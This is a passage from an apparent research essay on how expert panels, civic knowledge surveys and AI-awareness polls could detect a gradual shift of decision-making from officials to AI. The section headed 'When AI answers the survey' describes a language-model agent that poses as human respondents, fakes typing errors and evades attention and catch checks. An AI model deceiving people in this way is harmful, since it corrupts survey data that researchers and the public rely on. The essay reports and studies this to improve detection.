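Pessimistic experts would raise false alarms, but for a gradual loss of influence to AI, the more serious danger is that experts would report no change. Coppedge and colleagues defend the use of experts partly by arguing that democracy is a "high-profile phenomenon". A secretive government can hide the state of its economy, they write, but it can't hide that an election took place. Nearly everyone who lives in the country, studies it, or covers it for a foreign news or aid organisation has reason to follow the result.

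Few people follow how often an official overrules a program. In the town whose planning officers had come to approve whatever their software recommended, a local political scientist would see the same signatures on the same letters as before. If asked how widely the officers consult before making a decision, she would give the same answer as last year, and so would her four fellow experts. The model estimates error only from disagreement, so it would give their score a fairly narrow interval. The interval would be the same whether the experts knew that nothing had changed or simply had not heard about a change.

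Suppose one of the five finds out, perhaps from a sister who works in the planning office, and lowers her rating by one point. A plain average of the panel would fall by 0.2. If the model already gave her half the weight of each colleague, it would fall by 0.11. One year of dissent on one question would not reduce her influence much, but if she keeps seeing what the others miss, her estimated reliability will fall. V-Dem also checks for experts who make large changes to past ratings that others don't make. It examines fewer than 1% of active experts in a typical year and has removed fewer than a dozen in total, so it is unlikely to remove her, but her influence will stay small until the others find out too.

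Gradual change is hard to measure even when experts can see it. If the true level falls by 0.05 a year and an expert's thresholds are one unit apart, she has reason to change her rating only once in 20 years. Five experts with evenly staggered thresholds would change their ratings one at a time, about one every four years, and the score would fall in small steps. If all five had identical thresholds, the score would stay the same for up to 20 years and then drop all at once. Disagreement about where a 3 ends and a 2 begins, which the model corrects for, therefore helps the score track slow change.

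The questionnaire may encourage experts to repeat their earlier scores. According to the instructions for the elections survey, reproduced in *V-Dem Codebook v15* (Coppedge, Gerring and colleagues, 2025), returning experts will see their previous scores and are welcome to revise them. Seeing those scores probably prevents a lot of careless variation, but it also makes repeating last year's score the easiest answer when this year differs only slightly.

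Because experts can revise their earlier ratings, researchers may underestimate detection lag if they look only at the newest V-Dem file. Suppose software takes over a country's benefit decisions in 2025 and the experts realise this in 2028. If they then lower their ratings for 2025, 2026 and 2027, the March 2029 edition will show a decline that begins in 2025, while the March 2026 edition will show none. A researcher who used only the 2029 edition would conclude that the experts had noticed the change immediately.

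Comparing the two editions would reveal the delay of about three years. V-Dem keeps older editions in public archives, so researchers could already make this comparison for other kinds of change. A good test case would be a secret online surveillance programme with a known starting date that the press exposed between two editions. The earlier edition's ratings of government monitoring would show what experts believed before the exposure, and the later edition's would show how far back they revised their answers. This comparison would measure something close to detection capacity, with country experts as the audience, but it requires someone outside the panel to establish when the programme began.

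The ordinary publishing schedule adds a smaller delay. V-Dem releases each year's ratings the following March, and its annual scores are averages weighted by days. A change that an expert dates to 1 October affects only a quarter of that year's score, so its full effect would first be published almost 18 months later.

### What questions about AI would need

V-Dem could add questions on AI quite easily. It has added whole surveys before, and its Digital Society questions, introduced in 2019, go back to 2000 because experts rated the earlier years from memory and records. V-Dem could likewise ask an expert in 2027 to rate 2024, whereas the US Census Bureau can't fill in past years of its survey of firms. However, experts who know that AI became important may see more early signs of it than there were.

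The wording would have to capture officials' actual influence, not just their formal authority, such as the planning officers' signatures. One possible wording is "When national agencies use AI to prepare decisions about individuals, how far do officials determine the outcome?" The scale could run from officials approving almost everything without checking it to officials regularly examining the reasons and changing the result.

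Vignettes could show whether experts understand this question as intended. Suppose officials in two invented countries sign every decision. In the first, they spend a minute on each file and overturn 1% of the AI's recommendations. In the second, they spend half an hour and overturn 15%. Experts who gave both countries the same rating would be rating only whether officials sign the decisions. The overturn rate is ambiguous, however, because officials who use an excellent system may have little reason to overturn its recommendations. A more careful pair of vignettes would give the share of mistakes officials caught when auditors deliberately added some to the recommendations. Officials who caught 80% would still be exercising judgement, even if they rarely overruled the system in normal work, while officials who caught 5% would not.

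To detect the drift in standards that Little and Meng suspected, V-Dem would also need to give experts some of the same vignettes year after year. The invented country in a vignette doesn't change, so if the same experts gave it a 3 in 2027 and a 2 in 2030, their standards would have shifted, and the model could subtract that shift from their ratings of real countries.

Vignettes can't correct for experts' ignorance, however, because they include the facts, whereas real countries don't publish how many planted mistakes their officials catch. A panel on AI would need people who see the work from inside, such as auditors, caseworkers, union representatives and engineers, alongside the political scientists who make up most of V-Dem's network. V-Dem's impartiality rules would presumably exclude many of those who know most, since they work for the agencies that use the systems or the companies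 that sell them. As a compromise, V-Dem could test experts' knowledge by picking a few agencies whose decisions an auditor had already examined, asking experts what they thought the auditor had found, and giving more weight to those who came close. The experts' average error would also show how much informed outsiders know about who decides.

V-Dem would also need to account for the experts' own use of AI. The experts work in isolation so that their mistakes are largely unrelated, but their mistakes could become related if all five asked the same assistant to summarise the year in their country. If their errors had a correlation of 0.5, five experts would provide about as much information as 1.7 independent ones, and an uncertainty interval calculated as if they were independent would need to be 1.7 times as wide. V-Dem could ask experts which sources they used, or pay a random half of them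 to work without AI and compare the two halves. If the halves disagreed about how much AI influences government, V-Dem would still have to find out which half was right.

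## Surveys of what citizens know about politics

For decades, political scientists have measured how well the public understands its government by asking factual survey questions, such as which party controls the Senate. Anyone can check the right answers, which is an advantage over V-Dem's panels of experts. The scores are mainly evidence about the understanding step of collective epistemic capacity, but some also show whether news has reached people at all.

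Michael Delli Carpini and Scott Keeter designed the best-known short test, for Americans, in *Measuring Political Knowledge* (1993). It has five questions:

- What job does the current vice president, mentioned by name, hold?
- Who decides whether a law is constitutional?
- How large a majority does Congress need to override a president's veto?
- Which party has the most members in the House of Representatives?
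- Which party is more conservative?

A respondent's score is the number of right answers. Delli Carpini and Keeter thought five questions were enough to measure political knowledge because Americans who know one kind of political fact usually know other kinds too.

The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Annenberg Civics Knowledge Survey* (2026) concentrates on the US Constitution. In the latest wave, 35% of adults could not name the three branches of government, a result the Center describes as statistically unchanged. The share who could name freedom of speech as a First Amendment right fell from 79% in 2025 to 73%. In *Americans' Knowledge of Civics Increases, Annenberg Survey Finds* (2025), the Center had reported a significant rise, from 65% to 70%, in the share who could name all three branches, which the new figure appears to undo. Changes of five points are evidently close to the limit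 of what the survey can detect.

The International Civic and Citizenship Education Study (ICCS), run by the international research cooperative IEA, tests both recall and reasoning in students aged about 14. One question from an early cycle describes a boy who learns that badly paid children made his new shoes, and asks why he might refuse to wear them. In 2009 the study set its scale to an average of 500 and a standard deviation of 100, so that later cycles could show change. According to IEA's *ICCS 2022 international report and results now available online*, about 82,000 students from 3,400 schools took part, in 22 countries and two states of a 23rd. IEA reports that civic knowledge rose in many countries and fell in none between 2009 and 2016, but fell in six and rose in none between 2016 and 2022. School closures during the pandemic are a plausible cause, but the test is held only once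 every several years, so it cannot show when the fall began.

According to IEA's *ICCS 2027*, students in the northern hemisphere will take the next test between March and May 2027, and the international report will follow in 2028. If students' knowledge began to slip in 2023, the first international figures to show it would therefore appear five years later. Researchers held the field trial in early 2026. The test will be fully computer-based, and 12 education systems will also test students in grade 11.

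### Guessing and "don't know"

When a question has few possible answers, many people get it right by luck. Suppose a question has k options and everyone who doesn't know picks one at random. For every k − 1 guessers who are wrong, one is right, so the wrong answers reveal how many of the right ones were lucky:

share who know = share right − share wrong / (k − 1)

Annenberg's 2024 survey asked about 1,600 adults which party controlled each house of Congress. The Washington Times (2024) reported that 55% got the Senate right, on a question with only two possible answers. If the other 45% all answered wrongly, the formula gives 55 − 45/1, so only 10% knew. If 20% said they didn't know and 25% answered wrongly, it gives 55 − 25/1, so 30% knew. The estimate therefore depends on how many people said they didn't know, as well as how many answered correctly.

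The formula also assumes that wrong answers are blind guesses. Some people are confidently mistaken, perhaps because their knowledge of the Senate is a year out of date, and the formula then subtracts correct answers that were not lucky guesses. Others can rule out some of the options, so they guess correctly more often than the formula assumes.

Some people say "don't know" more readily than others, which can distort comparisons of their scores. Jeffery Mondak and Mary Anderson, in *The Knowledge Gap* (2004), calculated that about half of the difference between American men's and women's scores arose because men were more willing to guess. Surveys can reduce this distortion by discouraging "don't know", but doing so may uncover little hidden knowledge. When Patrick Sturgis, Nick Allum and Patten Smith (2008) pressed British respondents who had said "don't know" for their best guess, the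 guesses were no better than chance. Making everyone guess therefore helps when comparing groups, but an honest "don't know" is more useful than a random guess for estimating how many people know something.

### Looking up the answers

In the 2016 American National Election Study, 23% of people interviewed face to face knew that a senator's term is six years, compared with 45% of those who answered online. DeBell, in *Measuring Political Knowledge and Not Search Proficiency in Online Surveys*, cites this gap as a sign that many people look up answers when no interviewer is watching, although the two groups may also have differed in who agreed to take part. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Americans' Civics Knowledge Drops on First Amendment and Branches of Government* (2022) reports that fewer than half of Americans could name all three branches of government. In Annenberg's 2024 survey,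 65% could. Public knowledge rarely rises that much in two years, and moving a survey from the telephone to the web can produce such a jump.

Asking people whether they looked up answers doesn't work well, because many of them lie, as DeBell found. Researchers can instead add a "catch question" so obscure that anyone who answers it correctly has almost certainly searched for the answer. Using such questions, DeBell found that a strongly worded request not to look things up reduced lookups by about two thirds. Adding a promise, and a reminder for anyone caught, reduced the share of respondents who looked up answers to 3%. Showing a politician's photograph and asking people to type the person's job eliminated lookups, though chatbots that accept pictures may have made this less effective.

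Munzert et al. (2021) used a more direct method, recording which websites members of two online panels visited while they answered. In Germany, 23% looked something up at least once over several waves. In the United States, where the researchers had asked respondents to commit not to, fewer than 1% did. Lookups can therefore be kept low among cooperative people, but the request may not explain the whole difference, because the panels were also in different countries.

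For some purposes, looking up an answer isn't cheating, because someone who can find out in 30 seconds how long a senator serves has little need to memorise it. But people can only search for an answer once they have a question. A survey supplies the question, whereas in ordinary life nobody asks a benefits claimant whether software decided her case.

### Answers that cheer for a party

Republicans have been more likely than Democrats to say that the budget deficit rose under President Clinton, although it fell. Some may believe it rose, while others may know better, or not know either way, and give that answer to criticise a president they dislike. John Bullock, Alan Gerber, Seth Hill and Gregory Huber tried to separate these possibilities in *Partisan Bias in Factual Beliefs about Politics* (2015) by paying randomly chosen respondents for right answers. In their first experiment, small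 payments cut the gap between the parties' supporters by about 55%. In the second, payments for right answers cut the gap by about 60%, and by about 80% when people could also earn a smaller sum for admitting they didn't know.

Markus Prior, Gaurav Sood and Kabir Khanna found much the same for questions about the state of the economy in *You Cannot be Serious* (2015). Supporters of the two parties agreed more when they were either offered money or shown a simple on-screen appeal for accuracy.

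DeBell points out a problem with an earlier study of this type, which is that a dollar may motivate people to search the web instead of their memories. Web searches could explain part of the effect of paying for right answers, but not the extra effect of paying for "don't know", since someone who had found the answer would earn more by giving it. Much of the apparent disagreement seems to have come from people who didn't know the answer and hid this by repeating a party slogan. Payment is still an imperfect test of sincerity, because a respondent might give the answer she expects the researchers to count as right while believing something else.

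Wrong answers on a survey can come from mistaken belief or from party loyalty, and the difference matters to anyone tracking what a society has noticed. Better reporting might help if half the public believes that officials still make the decisions, but people who say so because their party is in office may already have heard otherwise. A rise in the score after an election could then mean only that the other party's supporters had started answering out of loyalty.

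### Fixed facts and recent changes

The share of votes needed to override a veto has not changed since 1789. Someone who learned it at school in 1975 will still answer correctly, even if she has ignored the news since. *The Question(s) of Political Knowledge* (Barabas, Jerit, Pollock and Rainey, 2014) sorts more than 300 survey questions by when the fact came about and by whether it concerns a particular policy. The questions below illustrate the four types.

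| | General politics | A particular policy |
|---|---|---|
| Settled long ago | What majority overrides a veto? | Which age group does Medicare mainly cover? |
| Changed recently | Which party now controls the House? | Has unemployment risen or fallen this year? |

They found that schooling mattered more for knowledge of settled facts, while media coverage helped people learn recent ones. A single score that mixes these types of knowledge can therefore stay level while one replaces another. Three of Delli Carpini and Keeter's five questions concern settled or nearly settled facts, as do almost all of Annenberg's questions about the Constitution. Events still affect scores on such questions a little. Annenberg's scores rose in 2020 and 2021, when impeachments and the pandemic kept the branches of government in the news, and then fell back.

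Only questions about recent facts test something like noticing, because people who answer them correctly must have updated what they knew. The best evidence comes from asking the same question before and after its answer changes. In January 2025, control of the US Senate passed from the Democrats to the Republicans. Suppose 55% of people said "Democrats" just before the change and 55% still said so a month later. If nobody said "don't know", the share of correct answers would have dropped from 55% to 45%, but the more important finding would be that hardly anyone had noticed the change. If the share saying "Democrats" instead fell to 20% within a month and 15% within a year, the survey would directly measure the public's detection lag.

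A change in Senate control is among the easiest political changes to notice because it has a date and follows an election. To measure whether citizens notice a slow change, a researcher would need an independent record of its course and survey questions worded the same way every year. But survey organisations often replace questions once they stop being topical.

### Comparing beliefs with official figures

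In its *Perils of Perception* surveys, the polling company Ipsos asks people to estimate features of their own society and compares the answers with official statistics. In 2014, French respondents guessed on average that 31% of the population was Muslim, when the figure was about 8%. Results like this are usually presented as evidence of prejudice or alarmist news.

David Landy, Brian Guay and Tyler Marghetis (2018) offer a less dramatic explanation in *Bias and ignorance in demographic perception*. People who are unsure of a proportion move their guess towards the middle of the scale, so they overestimate nearly all small groups and underestimate nearly all large ones. Someone who gives 70% weight to what she has seen and 30% to a starting guess of 50% will say 16% when the truth is 2%, and 78% when it is 90%. She will also underestimate changes. If the true share rises by ten points, her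 estimate will rise by seven, even if she has observed the rise perfectly.

Ipsos's 2017 edition asked people in 38 countries how their country's murder rate had changed since 2000. Only 7% thought it was lower, although it had fallen by 29% across the countries. Errors in judging percentages cannot explain this, since people only had to give a direction. They may have failed to notice a slow trend over 17 years, or they may simply assume that crime always rises. People who assume this would have given the same answer in any year, and would have looked well informed if murder had gone up. A better test of whether people notice trends is whether those in countries where murder rose were more likely to say so than those in countries where it fell.

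These surveys also depend on the official figure. Nobody can calculate how wrong the public is about something that no statistical office counts.

### Whether voters need the facts

Many political scientists think citizens can manage without much of this knowledge. In 1988 Californians voted on five competing, technical proposals to reform car insurance. Arthur Lupia, in *Shortcuts Versus Encyclopedias* (1994), found that voters who knew few details but knew which proposals the insurance industry supported voted much like the best-informed voters. They would have scored low on a knowledge test, which would have understated how well they could choose.

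In *Uninformed Votes* (1996), Larry Bartels estimated how Americans would have voted in presidential elections if everyone had been as well informed as the best-informed people of similar age, income, religion and other characteristics. Incumbents actually did about five percentage points better than they would have with these better-informed voters, and Democrats did almost two points better. So shortcuts had not fully made up for missing information, and individual errors had not cancelled out. The estimate assumes that information alone explains why well-informed people vote differently from others of the same background.

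In an experiment reported in *Political Ignorance and Collective Policy Preferences* (2001), Martin Gilens gave randomly selected people a specific fact, such as the recent fall in crime, which shifted their views on the related policy. The effect was greatest among people who already scored well on general political knowledge. They had the background to use the fact but had not come across it, and their test scores had not revealed this gap.

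The two sides are partly answering different questions. A shortcut helps people choose between options already put in front of them. The Californian voters needed no expertise in insurance because the industry knew its own interests, took sides in public, and left evidence that campaigners and reporters could follow. If AI systems slowly took over decisions in welfare offices and nobody had yet made an issue of it, voters would have no public positions to guide them. A low score on facts may therefore be tolerable for voting but still be a bad sign for people's ability to notice problems that nobody has raised.

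Chatbots could become a shortcut too, and not necessarily a bad one. *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search* (2025) found that people learned as much about politics from chatbots as from searching the internet themselves. But if most people got their political news from the same few AI systems, they could score very well on recent facts those systems covered, and the survey would not show what they had missed.

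### When AI answers the survey

All these scores measure what citizens know only if people gave the answers. *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research* (Westwood, 2025) describes a program that completes online surveys by itself. It gives a language model an invented person's age, education, income and politics, stores its earlier answers, and imitates human reading times and typing errors. It failed only ten of 6,000 trials of standard attention checks.

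The program's performance on a knowledge test is more worrying for these surveys. It answered 95.5% of questions about US state capitals correctly when playing someone with a postgraduate degree, and 30% when playing someone who had not finished high school. Researchers often check a knowledge scale by confirming that scores rise with education, and these invented respondents would have passed that check. The program also declined nearly all the tasks that are easy for AI but too hard for most humans, so a catch question might not expose it.

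Even a modest number of AI agents among the respondents could hide a decline in knowledge. If 45% of the public knows a fact one year and 40% the next, a survey of only people would show a drop of five percentage points. But if a tenth of the second sample is AI agents that are right 95% of the time, the result is 45.5% (0.9 × 40 + 0.1 × 95), and knowledge appears to have held steady.

Westwood showed that this is possible, not that it is common. In *Reply to Westwood* (2026), Rothschild, Barari and colleagues object that passing one questionnaire is much easier than keeping up a false identity on a survey platform that tracks accounts and devices over time. They also complain that Westwood withheld the program's code. The journal that published Westwood's paper rejected their reply. One of them works for the survey company Prolific, and another used to advise it. According to Retraction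 Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?*, a preprint funded by Prolific flagged fewer than 1% of some 4,800 responses from 12 companies and about 16% of 400 from Amazon's Mechanical Turk. Westwood answers that outsiders cannot verify this while Prolific keeps its detector private.

The most useful measurements so far of AI agents answering online surveys come from Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, because they first tried their detection tests on 211 people they observed in person, 2.4% of whom failed. Across seven online platforms, the failure rate ranged from 6% on Prolific, which is not significantly different from the in-person group, to 41% on Mechanical Turk. Some of those who failed may have been people pasting in text, not agents. Agents built by outside experts who had not seen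 the tests always failed. An agent built with full knowledge of the tests always passed, but it cost $6.23 to run per survey, and each survey paid only $1. Tchernichovski and Jacoby (2026), in *From authenticity ecosystems to human–AI hybrid societies*, are not reassured by this barrier, since the cost of running AI agents has been falling fast.

The main civic surveys are less exposed than these platforms. IEA tests students in schools, and Westwood thinks surveys that pick respondents from address lists are probably immune to agents that sign themselves up. But neither method stops a real person at home from asking a chatbot for the answer. Zhang and colleagues say their tests may miss this. In a knowledge survey, asking a chatbot has the same effect as looking up the answer but takes less effort.

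Surveys about AI may be affected most. Zhang and colleagues ended their questionnaire by asking how ethical it is to use AI to complete surveys. The average rating was 2.47 among responses that failed the tests and 1.04 among those that passed. Mechanical Turk responses averaged 2.33, well above the 0.86 average for the people in the room, but the two groups no longer differed significantly once the researchers removed the suspect responses.

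## Surveys of whether people know AI is involved in decisions about them

Pollsters usually can't check whether an AI system helped to decide a particular respondent's loan application, so most surveys have asked easier questions. A woman whose bank refuses her a loan may have heard that banks use AI to judge applicants, recognize credit scoring as an example of AI, know that AI assessed her own application, or know whether the bank would have lent her the money without it. People can know some of these things without the others, so each needs its own question. Knowing whether AI changed the outcome comes closest to noticing a loss of influence, and none of the main surveys measures it.

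### A quiz and a trend

*Public Awareness of Artificial Intelligence in Everyday Activities* (Kennedy, Tyson and Saks, 2023) describes a quiz that the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, gave to 11,004 US adults in December 2022. One of its six questions was "When using email, which of the following uses artificial intelligence (AI)?" The options were marking a message as read, scheduling a message, identifying spam (the right answer) and sorting messages by date. Respondents could also say they weren't sure.

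The spam question was the hardest, with 51% answering correctly, and the question about fitness trackers that analyse exercise and sleep was the easiest, with 68%. The other right answers were customer service chatbots (65%), product recommendations (64%), security cameras that spot strangers (62%) and recommended playlists (57%). Three in ten people got all six right, and about as many got two or fewer. Upper-income adults were more likely to get all six right (52%) than lower-income adults (15%).

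Some correct answers were guesses. On the spam question, 22% chose one of the three wrong options, so the usual correction for guessing lowers the share who knew the answer from 51% to about 44%. Other people may have picked the fitness tracker by elimination, since the other options were an oral thermometer, a home COVID-19 test and a pulse oximeter.

Kennedy and colleagues found that people who got one question right tended to get the others right too, which suggests that the quiz measures a single thing. But all six questions were fairly easy, so the quiz can't separate the well informed from the very well informed. None of the examples is a decision with serious consequences for the respondent, so someone could answer all six correctly without knowing that software ranks job applications.

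Pew also asks people how often they think they interact with AI. In August 2024, 27% of the public said at least several times a day, while 79% of AI experts thought that people in the United States did so (Pew Research Center, 2025). The public sample had 5,410 adults, according to Pew's *How the US Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence*, and the expert sample had 1,013 people, according to eWeek.

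The 52-point difference between 79% and 27% is not a measure of an awareness gap, because the 79% is a share of experts and the 27% is a share of the public. If every expert had believed that 60% of Americans encountered AI several times a day, all of them might have said that "people" do. The experts also had no record of what respondents had actually done, and they may have counted a spam filter that runs all day, while respondents counted only the times they opened a chatbot.

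*Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 5,119 adults, found that the share reporting contact with AI several times a day had risen to 36% by February 2026. The share who had heard a lot about AI was 48%, up from 26% in December 2022. These increases are far too large to be sampling error, but they don't show that people have become better at recognising AI. Chatbot use rose from 33% of adults in August 2024 to 49%, though the question wording changed slightly, and people generally know when they are using a chatbot. When Pew asked what kind of AI first came to mind, 29% named chatbots and only 1% mentioned work or jobs. The published results don't include a repeat of the 2022 quiz, which might have shown whether recognition had also improved.

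### Products used and AI recognised

Maese's *Americans Use AI in Everyday Products Without Realizing It* reports a Gallup survey of nearly 4,000 US adults from November and December 2024. When asked whether they had used an AI-enabled product in the past seven days, 36% said yes, 50% said no and 14% weren't sure. The survey also asked about six types of AI-enabled product, including weather apps, streaming services and online shops, and 99% of all respondents said they had used at least one in the past week, while 83% had used at least four. Gallup concluded that 64% of Americans, those who said no or weren't sure, use AI without realising it.

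This conclusion counts any use of a product with AI features as use of AI. Someone who checks a weather forecast may reasonably think of it as meteorology. Virtual assistants such as Siri and Alexa are a fairer test, because their main purpose is to respond to speech. Half of the respondents had used one, including 35% of those who said they had used no AI and 47% of those who weren't sure. These two groups of assistant users make up 24% of all adults (0.50 × 35 + 0.14 × 47), or nearly half of the people who had used an assistant. Gallup's finding therefore still holds, but it is weaker than the headline suggests.

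The survey could not measure how often people report AI when there is none, because only about 40 respondents had used none of the products, and some of them had probably encountered AI elsewhere.

### Having heard of AI in welfare decisions

None of these American questions concerns a decision by a public body. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *How do people feel about AI?* (2025) comes closer. The institute and the Alan Turing Institute surveyed 3,513 UK residents in October and November 2024 and asked whether they had heard of eight specific uses of AI.

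Most respondents had heard of driverless cars (93%), police facial recognition (90%) and large language models such as ChatGPT (61%). Only 24% had heard that AI can assess whether someone will repay a loan, and 18% that it can assess eligibility for welfare benefits. By contrast, the British government's tracker survey, *Public attitudes to data and AI*, finds that nearly everyone online has heard of AI in general.

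The researchers asked about personal experience only for language models, which 40% had used for at least one of the tasks listed, and mental health chatbots, which 7% had used. They left out the other uses because people would probably struggle to say whether they had experienced them. This was sensible, but it means the survey doesn't show how many benefit claimants know whether AI assessed their own claim. The 18% figure measures awareness among the public as a whole.

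Public concern is a poor measure of awareness. In the same survey, 59% were concerned about AI in welfare decisions, so at least 41% of the public were concerned about a use they hadn't heard of before the survey. Concern had risen from 44% in the first wave, which surveyed over 4,000 adults in Britain in November 2022 (Ada Lovelace Institute and The Alan Turing Institute, *How do people feel about AI?*, 2023). Awareness of AI in risk and eligibility assessments did not rise significantly between the waves. The Ada Lovelace Institute warns that such comparisons are only indicative, because the second sample added Northern Ireland and drew more heavily on some groups. A presentation from late 2025 (Modhvadia, in *How do people feel about AI?*) lists no third wave.

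| | Heard of the use | Recognises an example | Knows AI was involved in own case | Knows it changed the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pew quiz, 2022 | No | Six everyday uses | No | No |
| Pew trend questions, 2022–26 | AI in general | No | Impression only | No |
| Gallup, 2024 | No | No | Inferred from products used | No |
| Ada Lovelace and Turing, 2024 | Eight uses | No | Two kinds of chatbot | No |

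### Hits and false alarms

Two thirds of the British respondents said they had experienced AI-generated harm at least a few times, most often false information. It is unclear how they could tell that AI had produced it. Some were surely right, but others may have blamed AI for a lie told by a person. Telling the two groups apart would require an independent record of each case.

Suppose researchers survey 1,000 people and have records showing that AI helped decide 600 of their cases. Of those 600 people, 150 say AI was involved, as do 40 of the other 400. The headline figure is 19% (190 of 1,000). The hit rate, the share of affected people who know AI was involved, is 25% (150 of 600). The false-alarm rate, the share of unaffected people who wrongly believe AI was involved, is 10% (40 of 400).

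The awareness gap is the difference between how much AI is involved in people's lives and how much of it they recognise. Here it is 60% minus 15%, or 45 percentage points. Subtracting the headline figure instead would give 41 points, because the 40 false alarms would offset 40 of the people who missed AI's involvement.

The headline figure is even less reliable for following change. The table shows the original survey and three possible results a few years later.

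| | People affected | Affected who say yes | Unaffected who say yes | Headline | Hit rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original survey | 600 | 150 | 40 | 19% | 25% | 10% |
| AI spreads | 800 | 200 | 20 | 22% | 25% | 10% |
| People become more suspicious | 600 | 240 | 100 | 34% | 40% | 25% |
| People become better informed | 600 | 300 | 40 | 34% | 50% | 10% |

A newspaper would report the last two results the same way, but the suspicious public has only become more willing to say yes. Its hit rate still exceeds its false-alarm rate by 15 points, compared with 40 points for the informed public.

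Researchers who knew both rates from a small study with good records could also work backwards from a larger survey that had none:

share affected = (headline − false-alarm rate) / (hit rate − false-alarm rate)

With the original numbers this gives (0.19 − 0.10) / (0.25 − 0.10), or 60%. But when people are bad at telling the difference, a small error in the headline figure changes the result a lot. A margin of error of 1.6 points, the same as in Pew's latest survey, would put the share affected anywhere from 49% to 71%. The method also assumes that both rates are the same in the larger survey, which they won't be if its respondents have read more about AI.

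### Records of who was affected

Public registers of algorithms are an obvious source of ground truth, but the existing ones are incomplete. The British government made its register compulsory for central departments in 2024, yet Parliament's Public Accounts Committee counted only 33 records in January 2025, though the number has grown since. The US government's inventory for 2024 listed more than 1,700 uses of AI, but the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies were exempt. The difference between the two totals reflects reporting rules more than how much AI each government uses. Neither register covers private banks or employers.

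Even a complete register would list only systems, without the information about people that survey researchers need. An entry might describe how a department uses machine learning to choose which benefit claims staff should check, without showing whose claims the model chose. It's also not obvious who counts as affected, because the model scores every claim, so even claimants whose claims it let through had an AI-assisted decision.

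Researchers could use an agency's case files to determine who was affected, if claimants agreed to have the files matched to their survey answers. Gaps in the files would make the public look worse at spotting AI than it is. In the example, suppose the files miss 200 of the 600 affected people, and 50 of those 200 correctly said yes. The researchers would count those 50 as false alarms, along with the 40 real ones. They would then calculate a false-alarm rate of 15% (90 of the 600 people they believed were unaffected), when the true rate is 10%.

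One advantage of web browsing records over registers is that they follow individuals. Pew Research Center's *What Web Browsing Data Tells Us About How AI Appears Online* (2025) analyzes the browsing of 900 US adults in March 2025 and finds that about six in ten visited a search page with an AI-generated summary. In the 2026 survey by Gottfried and colleagues, 60% said they read such summaries.

The two figures agree, but they come from different people, a year apart, and seeing a summary isn't the same as reading it. Even if they came from one group, the people who said yes might not be the people who saw summaries. If 60% of a group are exposed and 60% say they are, the overlap can be anywhere from 20% to 60% of the group, so the share of exposed people who say so can be anywhere from 33% to 100%. Pew could narrow this range by asking the people whose browsing data it bought whether they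 had seen AI summaries. They had already agreed to share their data, according to Pew Research Center's *What Web Browsing Data Tells Us About How AI Appears Online*, though people who agree to this may be unusual in how much they think about technology.

### The news feed study

*I always assumed that I wasn't really that close to [her]* (Eslami, Rickman and colleagues, 2015) compared Facebook users' beliefs about their news feeds with a record of what Facebook's algorithm had done. The algorithm chose which of their friends' posts appeared in each user's feed. The researchers asked 40 users in and around Champaign, Illinois, to imagine that a friend called Sarah had posted something publicly, and to say whether the post would appear in their feed. Users could answer without having heard of an algorithm. Twenty-five of them (62.5%) did not know that Facebook filtered their feed. These users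 thought they missed posts because they scrolled too fast or visited too rarely.

The researchers then used their program, FeedVis, to show participants up to a week of posts in two columns, one with everything their friends had posted and the other with what Facebook had put in their feed. Many of those who hadn't known about the filter were surprised by how much longer the first column was.

They had noticed some of the filter's effects before but explained them differently. Seven had assumed that friends whose posts they never saw didn't post. Others thought a friend had left Facebook, or had chosen not to share things with them because they weren't close. If the same happens with welfare decisions, a claimant who doesn't know about scoring software will find another explanation for a refusal, and may blame the caseworker.

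FeedVis also partly showed how the filter had changed the outcome, because people could see the posts they would otherwise have received. When participants could rearrange a sample of posts, they moved only 17% of them between "shown" and "hidden". They were less happy with how the filter treated their friends, and moved 43% of those friends to a different category. More than half of the participants came to appreciate the filter during the study, so people who learn that a system has influenced them may still decide to keep it.

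People who already knew about the filter used Facebook more actively. They visited about 27 times a day on average, compared with seven for the others, and all of them had adjusted their feed settings. All seven participants who ran a Facebook page or group knew, probably because Facebook told them how many people each of their posts had reached. Neither length of membership nor the share of posts the filter hid made a noticeable difference. Eslami and colleagues conclude that exposure alone doesn't make people aware of an algorithm. That fits their results, although knowing about the filter may also have led some people to change their settings, and a sample of 40 can reveal only large differences.

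Twenty-one of the 40 participants were students or employees of the University of Illinois, so the 62.5% figure is not a good estimate for Facebook users in general. It is also old, since the main fieldwork ran from April to November 2013, according to Social Science Space, before a controversy over Facebook's experiments on users' emotions drew wide attention to the feed. Because every participant had a filtered feed, the study has a hit rate of 37.5% but no false-alarm rate. Some of the 15 who suspected a filter might have suspected one even if their feeds had been unfiltered.

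### Whether notices help

Two to six months after participants were shown the filter, 25 of the 30 who replied said they had changed how they used Facebook. But they had spent up to three hours in a laboratory looking at their own friends' posts. Most people learn that AI is involved from something much less vivid, such as a sentence in a letter or a privacy policy, if they learn of it at all.

The law often doesn't require organisations to tell people that AI is involved in a decision about them. EU data protection rules require disclosure of significant decisions made solely by automated means, which can exclude decisions that an official signs. The EU's Court of Justice narrowed this gap in 2023 by ruling that a credit score can count as an automated decision if the lender relies on it heavily. Once the EU AI Act's rules for high-risk systems apply, organisations will also have to tell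 people when such a system helps to make a decision about them.

Since 2023, New York City has required employers to notify job applicants if certain software plays a large part in hiring. In *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues report that student investigators checked 391 employers and found notices from only 13. Employers decide for themselves whether the law covers their software, so outsiders can't tell how many of the other 378 were breaking it.

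People may also ignore the notices they get. Jonathan Obar and Anne Oeldorf-Hirsch invited 543 students to join a fictitious social network, and 98% missed a clause in its terms that required them to give up their first-born child as payment. Clear labels on the product itself should work better, but some people may miss those too. Search engines generally label their AI summaries, and 10% of Americans in the 2026 Pew survey still weren't sure whether they had ever read one.

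A vague notice could make matters worse. If every benefits letter warned that the department "may use AI", more claimants would say that AI was involved in their case, whether or not it was. The hit rate and the false-alarm rate would both rise, as they do for the suspicious public in the table. A department could test whether a specific notice helps by sending one to a random half of the affected claimants, asking all claimants a month later whether AI was involved, and checking their answers against its files.

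### Whether familiarity makes people stop noticing

People may stop noticing AI as they get used to it. Bonnie Anderson and colleagues (2015) scanned people's brains as they looked at computer security warnings and found that visual processing dropped sharply the second time a warning appeared. People may also come to overlook a notice that accompanies every decision. In Pew's quiz, people were worst at recognising the spam filter, which had been sorting their email for years.

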